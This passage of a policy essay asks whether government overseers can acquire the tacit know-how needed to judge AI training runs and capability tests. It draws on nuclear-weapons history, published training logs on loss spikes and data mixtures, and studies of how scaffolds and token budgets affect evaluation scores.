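MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing, and it suited them to say that computers could not replace their experience. But neither the few laboratory staff who supported a ban nor the computing specialists denied that judgement mattered. The Soviet and British programmes also had to produce the nuclear material, an enormous industrial job, so the years they took are a poor measure of how hard it was to learn to design a weapon. Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos. And every other country's first test seems to have worked, which is a problem for the view that the skill passes only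 from person to person.

Fuchs's documents seem to have helped the Soviet team without saving it much work. They gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once, but its scientists still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. The team had strong physicists and Stalin's full support. A small agency that received a developer's complete records would not have the staff or chips to rebuild the missing skills in this way.

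*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995), a newspaper article published on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, called the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong". MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but that skills die with the people who have them unless those people train successors. If countries stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

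They did not say this would be impossible. A future government would know that the bomb had worked, which the wartime physicists did not, and it could draw on skills from the nuclear power industry. They also could not rule out someone making a crude device by taking short cuts. Disarmament researchers have since taken up the idea. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

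Michael Dennis takes a more modest position in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He argues that a country without the tacit knowledge will fail more often, spend more and take longer, but will probably not have to give up. He calls the lack of it a "show slower". He adds that skills can stop being tacit. In the early days of PCR, a method for copying DNA, a laboratory depended on the one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

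### Three physicists and a library

Livermore ran an experiment that counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Two began the work, a third joined later, and two finished it after three years. A weapons designer told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima explosion.

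The organisers let the physicists communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away by looking surprised, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which published declassified records of the project. Collins's laser builders, by contrast, could visit and telephone, and those who did neither failed.

The physicists did have advantages over the wartime scientists, since they knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty more years of published research. They also had help that a library does not offer. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how they wrote down any test they wanted, and anonymous weapons designers worked out the result and sent it back. An outsider studying AI training would be in a similar position if she could ask a developer how a run would have gone with a different data mixture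 and get an honest answer.

The laboratory had selected the physicists strictly, and they were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the project's reports, suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. He also thought that passing on real understanding was much harder than handing over blueprints.

Nautilus concludes that a country that wanted a bomb was limited by access to nuclear material, not by scientific know-how. This goes too far, because nobody built the device. Most of the trouble in the Soviet and British programmes came when engineers tried to make things, and a design on paper avoids that stage. But an overseer only has to judge a design, and the experiment is good evidence that able outsiders can get a long way towards that by reading and asking questions. However, the experiment took three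 years, which is a long time in AI, and the design they were working towards was about twenty years old.

A more recent objection comes from biology, where people have often found it reassuring that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak, with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio, warn against relying on this to prevent misuse. They think the term makes the barrier look higher than it is by lumping together routine laboratory skills, which beginners can learn in days or weeks, and expert judgement, which takes years. They recommend asking which skills a particular outcome depends on and how hard those are to learn, since some expert judgement may be very hard to acquire but unnecessary.

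The same distinction would improve the argument about AI oversight. People may learn to read a loss curve in weeks but need years to develop a sense of which ideas deserve an expensive test, and an overseer needs the first skill much more than the second. Jia and colleagues, however, are writing about biosecurity, where officials who overestimate the barrier may leave people unprotected. In AI oversight, caution means not underestimating the barrier, because a government that does so may believe its inspectors understand more than they do.

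### How far the comparison with AI training goes

Training a large model is hard for some of the same reasons that building the laser was. Engineers often do not know why a run behaves as it does, and small differences can matter, as when the K2 Team's mathematics recipe did not carry over to its smallest model. Developers can afford few full-scale runs, so they rely on small ablations, much as weapons designers relied on their programs, and must judge how far to trust the results.

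Published recipes can also mislead in the way the electrode equations did. A report may give a learning rate to several decimal places without saying whether doubling it would have worked just as well. A newcomer who copies it may spend weeks keeping to that exact value unnecessarily, and may change a different setting that was important.

The comparison is less helpful for judging safety, because a working laser visibly burned its target. When Collins moved on to gravitational-wave detectors, he could not tell which physicists had the skill. Some thought a working detector should pick up the waves that Joseph Weber said he was seeing, and others thought a working detector of that kind would pick up nothing. Fetz and Collins report that he was dismayed until he realised that the physicists could not tell either. Someone who has learned to train a model can show it, because the loss falls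 and the model scores well on tests. But when a safety test finds nothing wrong, the model may be safe or the test may be poor, and an inspector has no similarly clear way to tell which.

The greatest difference is that software can be copied exactly. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that copying a program is much easier than writing it, whereas people have to re-create a skill. A laboratory that received the electrode equations still had to cut the metal, but one that receives the K2 Team's code has, in effect, the electrodes. It also benefits from any useful habits the team never noticed, such as running an old cleaning script that happens to help. This is a good reason for a regulator to ask for code as well as descriptions of it.

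The new owner of an exact copy still needs the same data and a similar number of chips, and those chips will break down in their own way. She can use the copy to reproduce the old model, but she won't learn from it what to change to make a better one. That knowledge is closer to the judgement the weapons designer could not get into his textbook.

Training software also keeps records that the laser builders and crystal physicists did not have. The Glasgow group wrote down whose grease was on the thread only after they learned that it mattered. A training program can record the loss at every step, whether or not anybody expects to need it, so engineers can go back months later and look for a cause they had not suspected. But the program does not record why an engineer decided to leave a jump in the loss curve alone, unless she writes that down.

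## What published training records reveal about stability and data mixtures

A few AI teams have published records of their training runs, including what went wrong. These records are a more direct test of the second premise than the laser and bomb cases. If much of the know-how is tacit, a competent reader should often be unable to tell from them why the engineers made their choices. This section looks at how engineers respond when a run becomes unstable and how they choose the data mixture.

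All these runs are smaller than those of the leading companies. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining the K2 Team's flagship model took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European threshold, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 took about a tenth as many. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish no comparable logs, so outsiders cannot check whether those companies' runs go wrong in the same ways.

### What counts as a loss spike

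The loss falls during pretraining, but it varies from step to step because each step uses different text. A loss spike is a jump far above this normal variation. Some spikes last a single step and do no visible harm. Others last hundreds of steps and, according to *K2-V2*, sometimes leave the model with lower scores on later tests.

To count spikes, a team has to say how big a jump is abnormal. The K2 Team used the same formula in *K2-V2*, from December 2025, and in *K2-Horizon*, from November 2026:

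z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here y is the loss at the current step, and m is the median loss over roughly the preceding 1% of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the loss and m over the same steps. The constant 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation. Medians are useful because a few earlier spikes barely change them.

Suppose the median m is 0.89 and the MAD is 0.008. One typical fluctuation is then 1.4826 × 0.008, or about 0.012. A loss of 1.07 is 0.18 above the median, so z is about 15, which is close to the figures for a real jump in the flagship's run. The team says a spike starts when z rises above 5, which here means a loss above about 0.95. The spike ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

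During the run, the K2 software uses a cruder test. It rewinds the run only if the loss has been above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and above 1.2 at least once. The jump to 1.07 lasted one step, so it did not trigger a rewind, and training continued unaffected. These thresholds suit one run at one stage, and someone has to reset them if the usual loss shifts.

Training loss can shift for harmless reasons. When the K2 Team changed the flagship model's data mixture, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 and stayed above 0.88 for the rest of pretraining. The two figures are not comparable, because the model was predicting different text. An inspector who saw the curve without knowing about the switch would probably think something had gone badly wrong, though a one-sentence explanation would correct the mistake.

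### How often the K2 runs spiked

Engineers can respond to a spike by waiting for the loss to come back down, going back to a saved copy of the model, skipping the text that seemed to set it off, or changing a setting such as the learning rate. Waiting loses no progress if the spike is narrow, but going back discards all the training since the copy was saved. The K2 Team uses "restart" for a return to the latest copy, at most 250 steps earlier, and "rollback" for a return to an older one. The flagship's deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, nearly 1% of its pretraining.

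*K2-Horizon* gives spike counts for every model. Rewinding to a saved copy discards whatever the model has learned since, so the team counted spikes on discarded branches separately from those in the finished run.

| Model (parameters) | Steps | Spikes in the finished run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
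| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, first data mixture | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, second data mixture | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The team trained the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models on the same text in the same order, with settings scaled to their size. Their loss curves nearly coincide after adjustment for the final level. Yet the smaller model spiked four times as often in its finished run and needed 43 rollbacks, compared with 13 for the larger one. Neither the text nor size alone can explain the difference, since the 3.7-billion-parameter model needed only one rollback.

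An inspector who had never seen a loss curve could learn from this table that dozens of rollbacks can be normal. But the normal range is so wide that she could rarely tell from the number of rollbacks whether a team had done something wrong.

The K2 Team tested whether the gradient norm, which measures how large an adjustment the latest text calls for, gives early warning of a spike. It rises in the last ten steps before one, and each standard deviation of increase multiplies the odds of a spike by 1.9 under the first data mixture and 1.8 under the second. Between 11 and 100 steps before a spike, it gives no measurable warning. The team adds that the late rise may be part of the spike itself.

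Hardware failures are also hard to predict. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, analyses a cluster of 504 GPUs that was training a 102-billion-parameter model. Lablup compared 751 measurements with ten GPU failures and found that no single measurement stood out consistently before the different types of failure. If experienced engineers can anticipate these failures, they are not relying on any one measurement.

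Their response afterwards involves more judgement. Near step 199,555, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run restarted from the copy saved at step 199,500. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there. The run got past that point only after a rollback to step 196,000. It then began spiking a few hundred steps later and restarted more than forty times from step 200,500, until a rollback to step 200,000 got it through.

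The team deliberately did not program the software to go back further after repeated failures, so that an engineer would look at the problem and decide how far to go. *K2-Horizon* reports that the engineers went back 3,500 steps the first time and 500 the second, but doesn't explain why. Decisions like this look tacit from outside, but this one may have been a guess, and a crude written rule, such as doubling the distance after each failure, might have worked nearly as well.

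The older and newer K2 reports show how written advice can go wrong. *K2-V2* reports that nearly all of a 70-billion-parameter model's spikes came in the first 40% of training, and it advises readers to expect instability early. In the newer runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, only 43% to 67% of spikes came in that period, and 43% is close to an even spread. The one new model whose learning rate fell steadily, as the older model's had, got 91% of its spikes early. The team therefore suspects that the constant learning rate caused the later spikes.

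The 2025 advice was correct for the 2025 run. The team did not mention that it might depend on the learning rate schedule, presumably because they did not know yet. A newcomer who followed the advice and relaxed after the first third of a newer run would have been caught off guard, and the team would have been too, less than a year earlier.

### What causes spikes

Engineers could write down how to prevent spikes if they knew the cause, but they have several possible explanations. Besides the learning rate, the K2 Team cites work that blames AdamW, the standard method for adjusting a model's weights to reduce its errors, because some of its running averages lag behind the model. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares a spike to a ball thrown out of a steep valley, which happens when the training steps are too long for the slope. This account gives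 an exact stability limit, but a small model that Farid trained exceeded it by 5% to 14% in several directions without the loss growing out of control, so crossing the limit is a poor warning sign.

Another recent explanation is rounding error. Before predicting a token, a model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to all of them should change nothing. AdamW tends to push the average score away from zero. This would be harmless with exact arithmetic, but to save time and memory, engineers usually do the calculation in a 16-bit format that gets coarser as numbers get larger. The format is accurate to about 0.01 near 1, but near 100 it can represent only multiples of 0.5, so scores of 100.2 and 100.4 become 100 and 100.5, and the gap between them more than doubles.

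Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested whether numerical precision affects training stability. They trained models of 28 million parameters and varied only the precision of the output layer, which calculates the scores. The least precise models broke down first, the usual 16-bit set-up broke down later, and models with full 32-bit precision stayed stable in all five repetitions. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each breakdown. Three quite different remedies all kept this error small, which suggests they work for the same reason.

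Chen and colleagues studied what they call time-bomb spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates permanently. The K2 flagship's spikes were mostly brief (half of those under the first mixture lasted four steps or fewer), so rounding in the output layer may have had little to do with them. The time-bomb study also used tiny models and provoked spikes in them with abnormally high learning rates, a method that Wortsman and colleagues had used in 2023 to reproduce large-model instabilities with little compute. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully carry over to spikes that arise naturally in larger models.

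They also tried skipping the batches of text that set off brief spikes, but this only postponed the next spike. Masking the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well. The K2 Team's trouble near step 199,538 fits this, since the same text caused a spike when the run restarted from one saved copy but not from an earlier one. The text seems to set off a weakness already in the model.

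An outsider who cannot explain why a run spiked is therefore in much the same position as the people who trained the model. Nobody knows the cause yet, so this is not a case of tacit knowledge. Testing any of the proposed explanations at full scale would require a large training run.

### Failures that leave the loss looking normal

*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes growing a 120-billion-parameter model in stages from a small one on a single machine with eight GPUs. Loss spikes are easy to see, but several of Shravan's failures were silent. The loss or the saved model still looked plausible after the run had broken a condition it depended on. He considers these the expensive failures because they pass every quick check. He also marks which of his claims rest on released files, which on saved logs, and which on records of training sessions that nobody stored permanently. An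 auditor would find these labels more useful than a clean loss curve.

*K2-Horizon* reports a milder example. Partway through the middle stage of training, the 3.7-billion model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 28 points and its score on a mathematics test by about 15, with no jump in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next test. The loss alone would not have revealed the drop, and a single test at that point would have badly underestimated the model.

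Hugging Face had more trouble training SmolLM3, its 3-billion-parameter model. The team planned to train it on 11 trillion tokens. After about one trillion, the loss was still falling, the test scores were still rising, and nothing in the logs looked wrong. But when the team compared it with a saved copy of its previous model, SmolLM2, from the same point in training, the new model was doing worse, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters.

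The engineers had already tested nearly everything that differed between the two models. The main exception was that SmolLM3 was too big for one GPU, so they had split each layer between two. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split, and the split version did worse because both GPUs were using the same random seed to set their starting weights, which made the two halves of each layer correlated from the start. Within a day of noticing the gap, the team found the bug and fixed it with a line or two of code, then restarted the whole run. The reset and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth as many as the final run.

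The ablations missed the bug because all of their 3-billion-parameter models used the split. An ablation compares versions of a model, so it cannot reveal a fault that they share. The bug may also have influenced the choice of optimizer. Two newer alternatives to AdamW kept diverging at this size, and the team chose AdamW partly for its stability. The team later suspected that the bug had caused the divergence but has not confirmed it.

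Comparing the run with files from an earlier one revealed the problem, and doing so required no special instinct. Hugging Face advises others to ask the developers of open models for their intermediate checkpoints so they can make such comparisons, and the K2 Team has released 380 of its own. An outsider with the same files could have noticed the gap, although she might have taken longer than a day to find the seed.

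### Choosing the data mixture

Data mixtures are hard to choose because sources that look good can make a model worse. Hugging Face gives the example of arXiv, an archive of scientific papers that contains a great deal of knowledge, but in a narrow academic style. Adding it can hurt a small model. Loss is also an unreliable guide to choosing data. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because Wikipedia is easier to predict, but the model isn't necessarily more capable.

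Any source also reduces the share of the mixture left for the others. A team cannot train on only the best text, because there is too little of it. Only 54 billion tokens of suitable mathematics were available for SmolLM3's first stage. Even at 3% of the mixture, the model would be trained on them about five times, and too much repetition can do harm.

In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team explains why it kept synthetic solutions to mathematics problems without checking the answers. A worked solution that ends in a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so filtering out every wrong one would throw away more good examples than bad. An auditor who found millions of unchecked solutions might mistake this choice for carelessness.

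Teams run ablations because intuition is unreliable. To choose the ratio of two English web collections, Hugging Face trained the full-size SmolLM3 on 100 billion tokens at each of five ratios, from 20/80 to 80/20. The 50/50 and 60/40 mixtures did best across its tests, and it chose 50/50. To choose mixtures for later stages of training, it took a copy of the model at around 7 trillion tokens and briefly continued training it on altered mixtures, such as 40% of the old mixture and 60% of a new mathematics collection.

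Some of the results contradicted published advice. One research team had recommended a mixture with 25% code, arguing that code improves a model's reasoning in general. When Hugging Face tried this, scores on English tests dropped significantly. Scores with 10% code were no better than with none. Hugging Face kept the 10% anyway because it wanted the model to be able to write code, a choice that ablations could not settle.

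The team ran more than 100 ablations, which together used about 40% as much computing time as the final run. In earlier projects, it had also tried automatic methods of setting the data proportions, but these mostly recommended using more of whatever was plentiful and did not beat careful manual tests. Hugging Face calls the whole process a mix of principled methods, experiments and "a little bit of alchemy".

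### Why a published recipe may not carry over

Some of what these teams learned does transfer. The K2 Team found that the best learning rate falls with the square root of the number of parameters in use, so a model four times as large needs about half the rate. The team's settings follow this rule from its smallest model to its flagship. Hugging Face also publishes the kind of tolerance that was missing from the laser builders' equations. In its tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, two learning rates that differed tenfold gave similar results, but a rate ten times higher than the larger of the two made the loss diverge almost immediately.

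Data mixtures transfer less well from small models to large ones. The K2 Team compared three mixtures in test models of 1.5 billion parameters. The one rich in worked instructions scored best, averaging 40.5 across 13 tests, and the one rich in web text scored worst, at 36.6. The team did not trust this ranking, because it expected the benefit of instructions to level off quickly and the benefit of web text to grow with model size.

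It therefore trained 33 small models on each mixture and fitted formulas for how the loss fell as the models and the amount of text grew. It extended these formulas to the full-size models and used its older experiments to convert the predicted losses into test scores. The order of the mixtures then reversed, with a predicted score of 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one at about 31 billion parameters.

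The team followed the prediction, so it never measured how the instruction-heavy mixture would have done at full size. It extrapolated its formulas about 20 times beyond the largest test model and 340 times beyond the largest amount of text tested, and the predicted gap is only about two points. The prediction may well be right, but proving it to a regulator would take another full run. The K2 Team thinks the mixture mattered less than adding new and varied data.

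Techniques can also fail outright at a larger scale. Shravan had a method that worked in models of under a billion parameters but made the loss diverge at 120 billion. SmolLM3's first launch ran far too slowly because the program that fed it text built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, and the test runs had all been short. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 machines but not in tests with two to four. Five organisations were sharing the monitoring data, and Lablup thinks none of them could have found the cause alone. An inspector who interviewed only one team would therefore have got only part of the answer.

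A reader can also overestimate the expertise behind a recipe. The K2 flagship's data mixture changed because the run had started before all the data was ready, according to a footnote in *K2-Horizon*, though the change might look carefully timed. *K2-V2* gives its mixture to six decimal places, but those figures depend partly on how often the team repeated documents that appear many times on the web, and the team says it chose those weights heuristically after small experiments. The decimals make the mixture easy to copy but provide very little evidence about whether a different one would have worked.

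### How much of this is tacit

Hugging Face's playbook calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and says that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. But it also says that two or three people with enough computing power could probably now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which was among the best open-weight models of 2024.

The two claims are compatible if those two or three people are already good at it. They would also start with more help than Meta's engineers had, since Llama 3's design is now public, along with newer datasets and bug fixes. The second claim therefore suggests that know-how becomes public within a year or two, though the first is evidence that there is always more of it. Neither claim shows whether two or three regulators could do the same.

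Hugging Face's team had trained several generations of models before SmolLM3, yet it says that something new goes wrong in every run. This agrees with Mertens and colleagues' finding that efficiency varies almost as much among one company's models as it does between companies. Experience seems to help most after something has gone wrong. When SmolLM3's loss became noisier, the engineers found the cause quickly because they had seen the same bug before. The program had been reading files from start to finish, so one long, poor-quality file of code could fill a whole batch.

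That clue is now published, so the next team can learn it by reading. Most of the other examples are also not tacit in the strict sense.

| What an outsider might not know | Why she does not know it |
|---|---|
| The leading companies' mixtures, training logs and methods of predicting large runs from small ones | Secret |
| That two GPUs can share a random seed, that storage may fail only at 60 machines, or that the timing of spikes may depend on the learning rate | Unwritten until a team published it |
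| What causes most spikes, and whether the rejected data mixture would have been worse at full size | Costly, and nobody has found out |
| How far to go back when a spike repeats | Mostly unwritten, although a simple rule might do |
| Which of many possible experiments to run, and when to stop testing and start training | Probably tacit in the strict sense |

The last row is short, but it matters to anyone who wants to build a better model. Hugging Face tells its readers to learn what is worth testing, and to ask whether a change will help the intended use and whether it will make training more efficient. Those two questions are not enough to choose 100 ablations. The gap is less serious for an overseer, who has to judge the experiments a company ran and notice if it left out an important one.

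This count probably understates the tacit part, because written records leave out knowledge that people cannot write down. Runs at the leading companies could also depend on more tacit knowledge. Hugging Face says that instabilities become more frequent at scale, and Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every half hour. The leading companies may have automated more of their response to failures, or they may rely more on a few people who have seen such problems before. The K2 and Hugging Face engineers had all trained models together before they wrote their accounts, so we cannot tell from the accounts whether a newcomer could have succeeded with them alone.

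## Whether outsiders can measure what a model can do

Missing know-how could do the most harm in testing, because the resulting mistakes can go uncorrected. A tester who gets poor performance out of a capable model may tell a government that the model is safe, and nobody will correct him until someone else gets better performance out of it. An inspector who misreads a loss curve, by comparison, will probably ask the engineers a foolish question, and they will correct her. Testing is therefore a good place to check the third premise, that overseers need the engineers' tacit knowledge.

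Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, by which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A test records only what the model did under the tester's conditions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that a score is an inference about ability, though people usually present it as a direct measurement. Inferring ability from success is much safer than inferring inability from failure. A model that breaks into the network without cheating can evidently do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested badly.

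### What elicitation involves

A tester trying to draw out a model's best performance decides how to word the task and which tools to supply. She chooses or writes the scaffold, the software that gives the model the task, runs the commands it writes and shows it the results. She also decides how many attempts the model gets, how many tokens it can use on each, and whether to train it further on similar tasks.

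*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a METR web page, describes how METR tests a new model. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they pick a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and check whether it had enough tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

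Anyone can read that list, but it does not explain how to recognise a failure unrelated to the model's ability. If an agent gives up because it misread a tool's output, the tester has to decide whether to rewrite the tool or count the failure. People who have watched many agents fail are presumably better at judging such cases.

| Part of elicitation | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Public guides, and some trial and error with the model |
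| Tools | Knowledge of the subject, such as which programs a hacker would use |
| Scaffold | Public software to start from, and practice to adapt it |
| Number of attempts | Money, and a written rule for counting successes |
| Token budget | Money, and the developer's own budget for comparison |
| Further training | The weights or the company's help, chips, and some skill in post-training |
| Safeguards switched off | The company's permission |

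Practice matters most for the scaffold and for further training. An outsider without the company's permission may never get to test her skill, because the public version of a model may refuse the dangerous tasks she wants to measure.

### Two honest testers

Counting attempts takes no skill, but how testers do it can change whether they conclude that a model can do a task. If a model succeeds on 20% of single attempts, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. Suppose a company's policy requires stronger controls once a model "can" do the task. A tester who reports the 20% average might conclude that the model usually can't, while one who reports whether it ever succeeded in ten attempts would most likely conclude that it can.

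Two testers can follow the same rule exactly and still disagree. If each makes ten attempts and the threshold is three successes, this model meets it about 32% of the time, so the testers would reach opposite verdicts about 44% of the time. To agree reliably, they would need many more attempts or a threshold further from the model's true success rate.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished in 6 of 10, according to a news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The difference could be due to chance. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, about 27% of ten-attempt tests would produce 3 or fewer successes, and about 26% would produce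 6 or more. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also solved an industrial control system test that no earlier model had beaten.

The figure of 89% assumes that attempts are independent, and METR's results suggest that they often aren't. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest, for an overall success rate of roughly half. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten tries would be enough to solve practically every task at least once, but about a third would have stayed unsolved. An outsider therefore cannot convert between a published average and a "succeeds at least once" figure without results for each task, which a developer could easily publish.

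If a criminal can retry unnoticed, the share of tasks a model solves at least once is the more useful figure, but if a failed attempt would alert the victim, the success rate for single attempts matters more. Published reports can contain both. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, gives an average success rate of 59% on one set of tests and says that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once" on another. A regulator could not compare these two results directly, because they measure different things.

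### How much the tester's choices change the score

The evidence is most consistent for token budgets. AISI reports that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for The Last Ones, and that no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder, a news site, reports that in another AISI study models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. On software tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released over eighteen months and found that performance rose by about the same amount each time the budget was multiplied, with no plateau. A tester who uses fewer tokens than another should therefore expect a lower score, however skilled she is.

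Even so, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt when it tracks growth in the length of hacking tasks that models can do. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that a fixed cap keeps results comparable, and that without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a figure. The cap works for measuring a trend, but it would badly mislead an official who wanted to know what the newest model could do. AISI states the cap openly, so she can allow for it. Someone who can afford only a small budget will also understate what the model can do, perhaps without realising.

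Scaffolds are harder to assess. In a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites that result and reports a more controlled test. Starace ran five models with each of three scaffolds, three times per question, on GAIA, a set of general office-type questions that require web browsing and file reading. One scaffold was a simple loop of planning and acting, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a full plan before it started.

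The choice of scaffold had the largest effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, its scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points, compared with 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus also gained more from the elaborate scaffolds on these questions than Anthropic's weaker models did. Before collecting any data, Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

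The 28-point difference excludes the many Opus runs that a software fault broke. When Starace counted them as failures, the difference fell to 14 points. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the difference. To save money, he ran every model with its reasoning mode off, though most people would turn it on for hard problems.

A change of scaffold can also reorder models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares the four scaffolds that come with one benchmark. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold but came last under another. How often this happens depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how far different scaffolds agree in ranking the same models,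 where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates range from 0.15 (a very uncertain figure) on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one where agents must reproduce scientific results.

Other results are less dramatic. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three coding scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks, and reports that several of the differences in pass rate were within the noise. Starace also cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds, in which the models' scores shifted but their ranking stayed stable. An official who only needs to know which of two models is stronger can probably rely on a competent outsider, but should be more careful about an outsider's finding on whether either model crosses a fixed threshold.

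It is also unclear how much of a good scaffold's benefit comes from skill. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), researchers made an agent stop and report its difficulties while it played puzzle games. Its scores rose, but it used more tokens in every comparison, and the higher-scoring scaffolds cost more. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra spending caused the improvement. If it did, an unskilled tester with more money might have got the same result from a simpler scaffold.

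These experiments all compared pieces of software, most of which an outsider could download, rather than experienced testers with inexperienced ones. They are good evidence that a careless tester can be off by 10 or 20 points, but only weakly suggest that avoiding such errors takes tacit knowledge. It certainly takes some labour. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the rest.

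Academics often don't even test the best models available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. On a capability index from Epoch AI, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Most papers do not state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that did state it, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

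Among the full-text articles about reasoning models, only 21.2% said whether the reasoning mode was on. Reporting that setting takes one sentence and no experience of frontier training. Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why academics chose the models they did, but list slow publication and lack of access among the possible reasons. They warn that a paper about an old model is not necessarily wrong about new ones. But small shortfalls can compound. In their illustration, a tester who gets 90% of the possible performance on each of nine settings ends up with 39% overall if the settings are independent. They stress that in practice the settings interact, and one can make up for another.

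### Where outsiders have done well

AISI says its staff have studied more than 30 frontier systems since the government set it up in 2023. Their most striking result is from Zero Energy, a simulated company network much harder to break into than The Last Ones. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the purpose as testing whether models can find and use a route of their own.

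AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose 12 runs probably cost around $2,000 in total. AISI's staff could measure this ability even though they had failed to predict it. The institute's chief executive wrote that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

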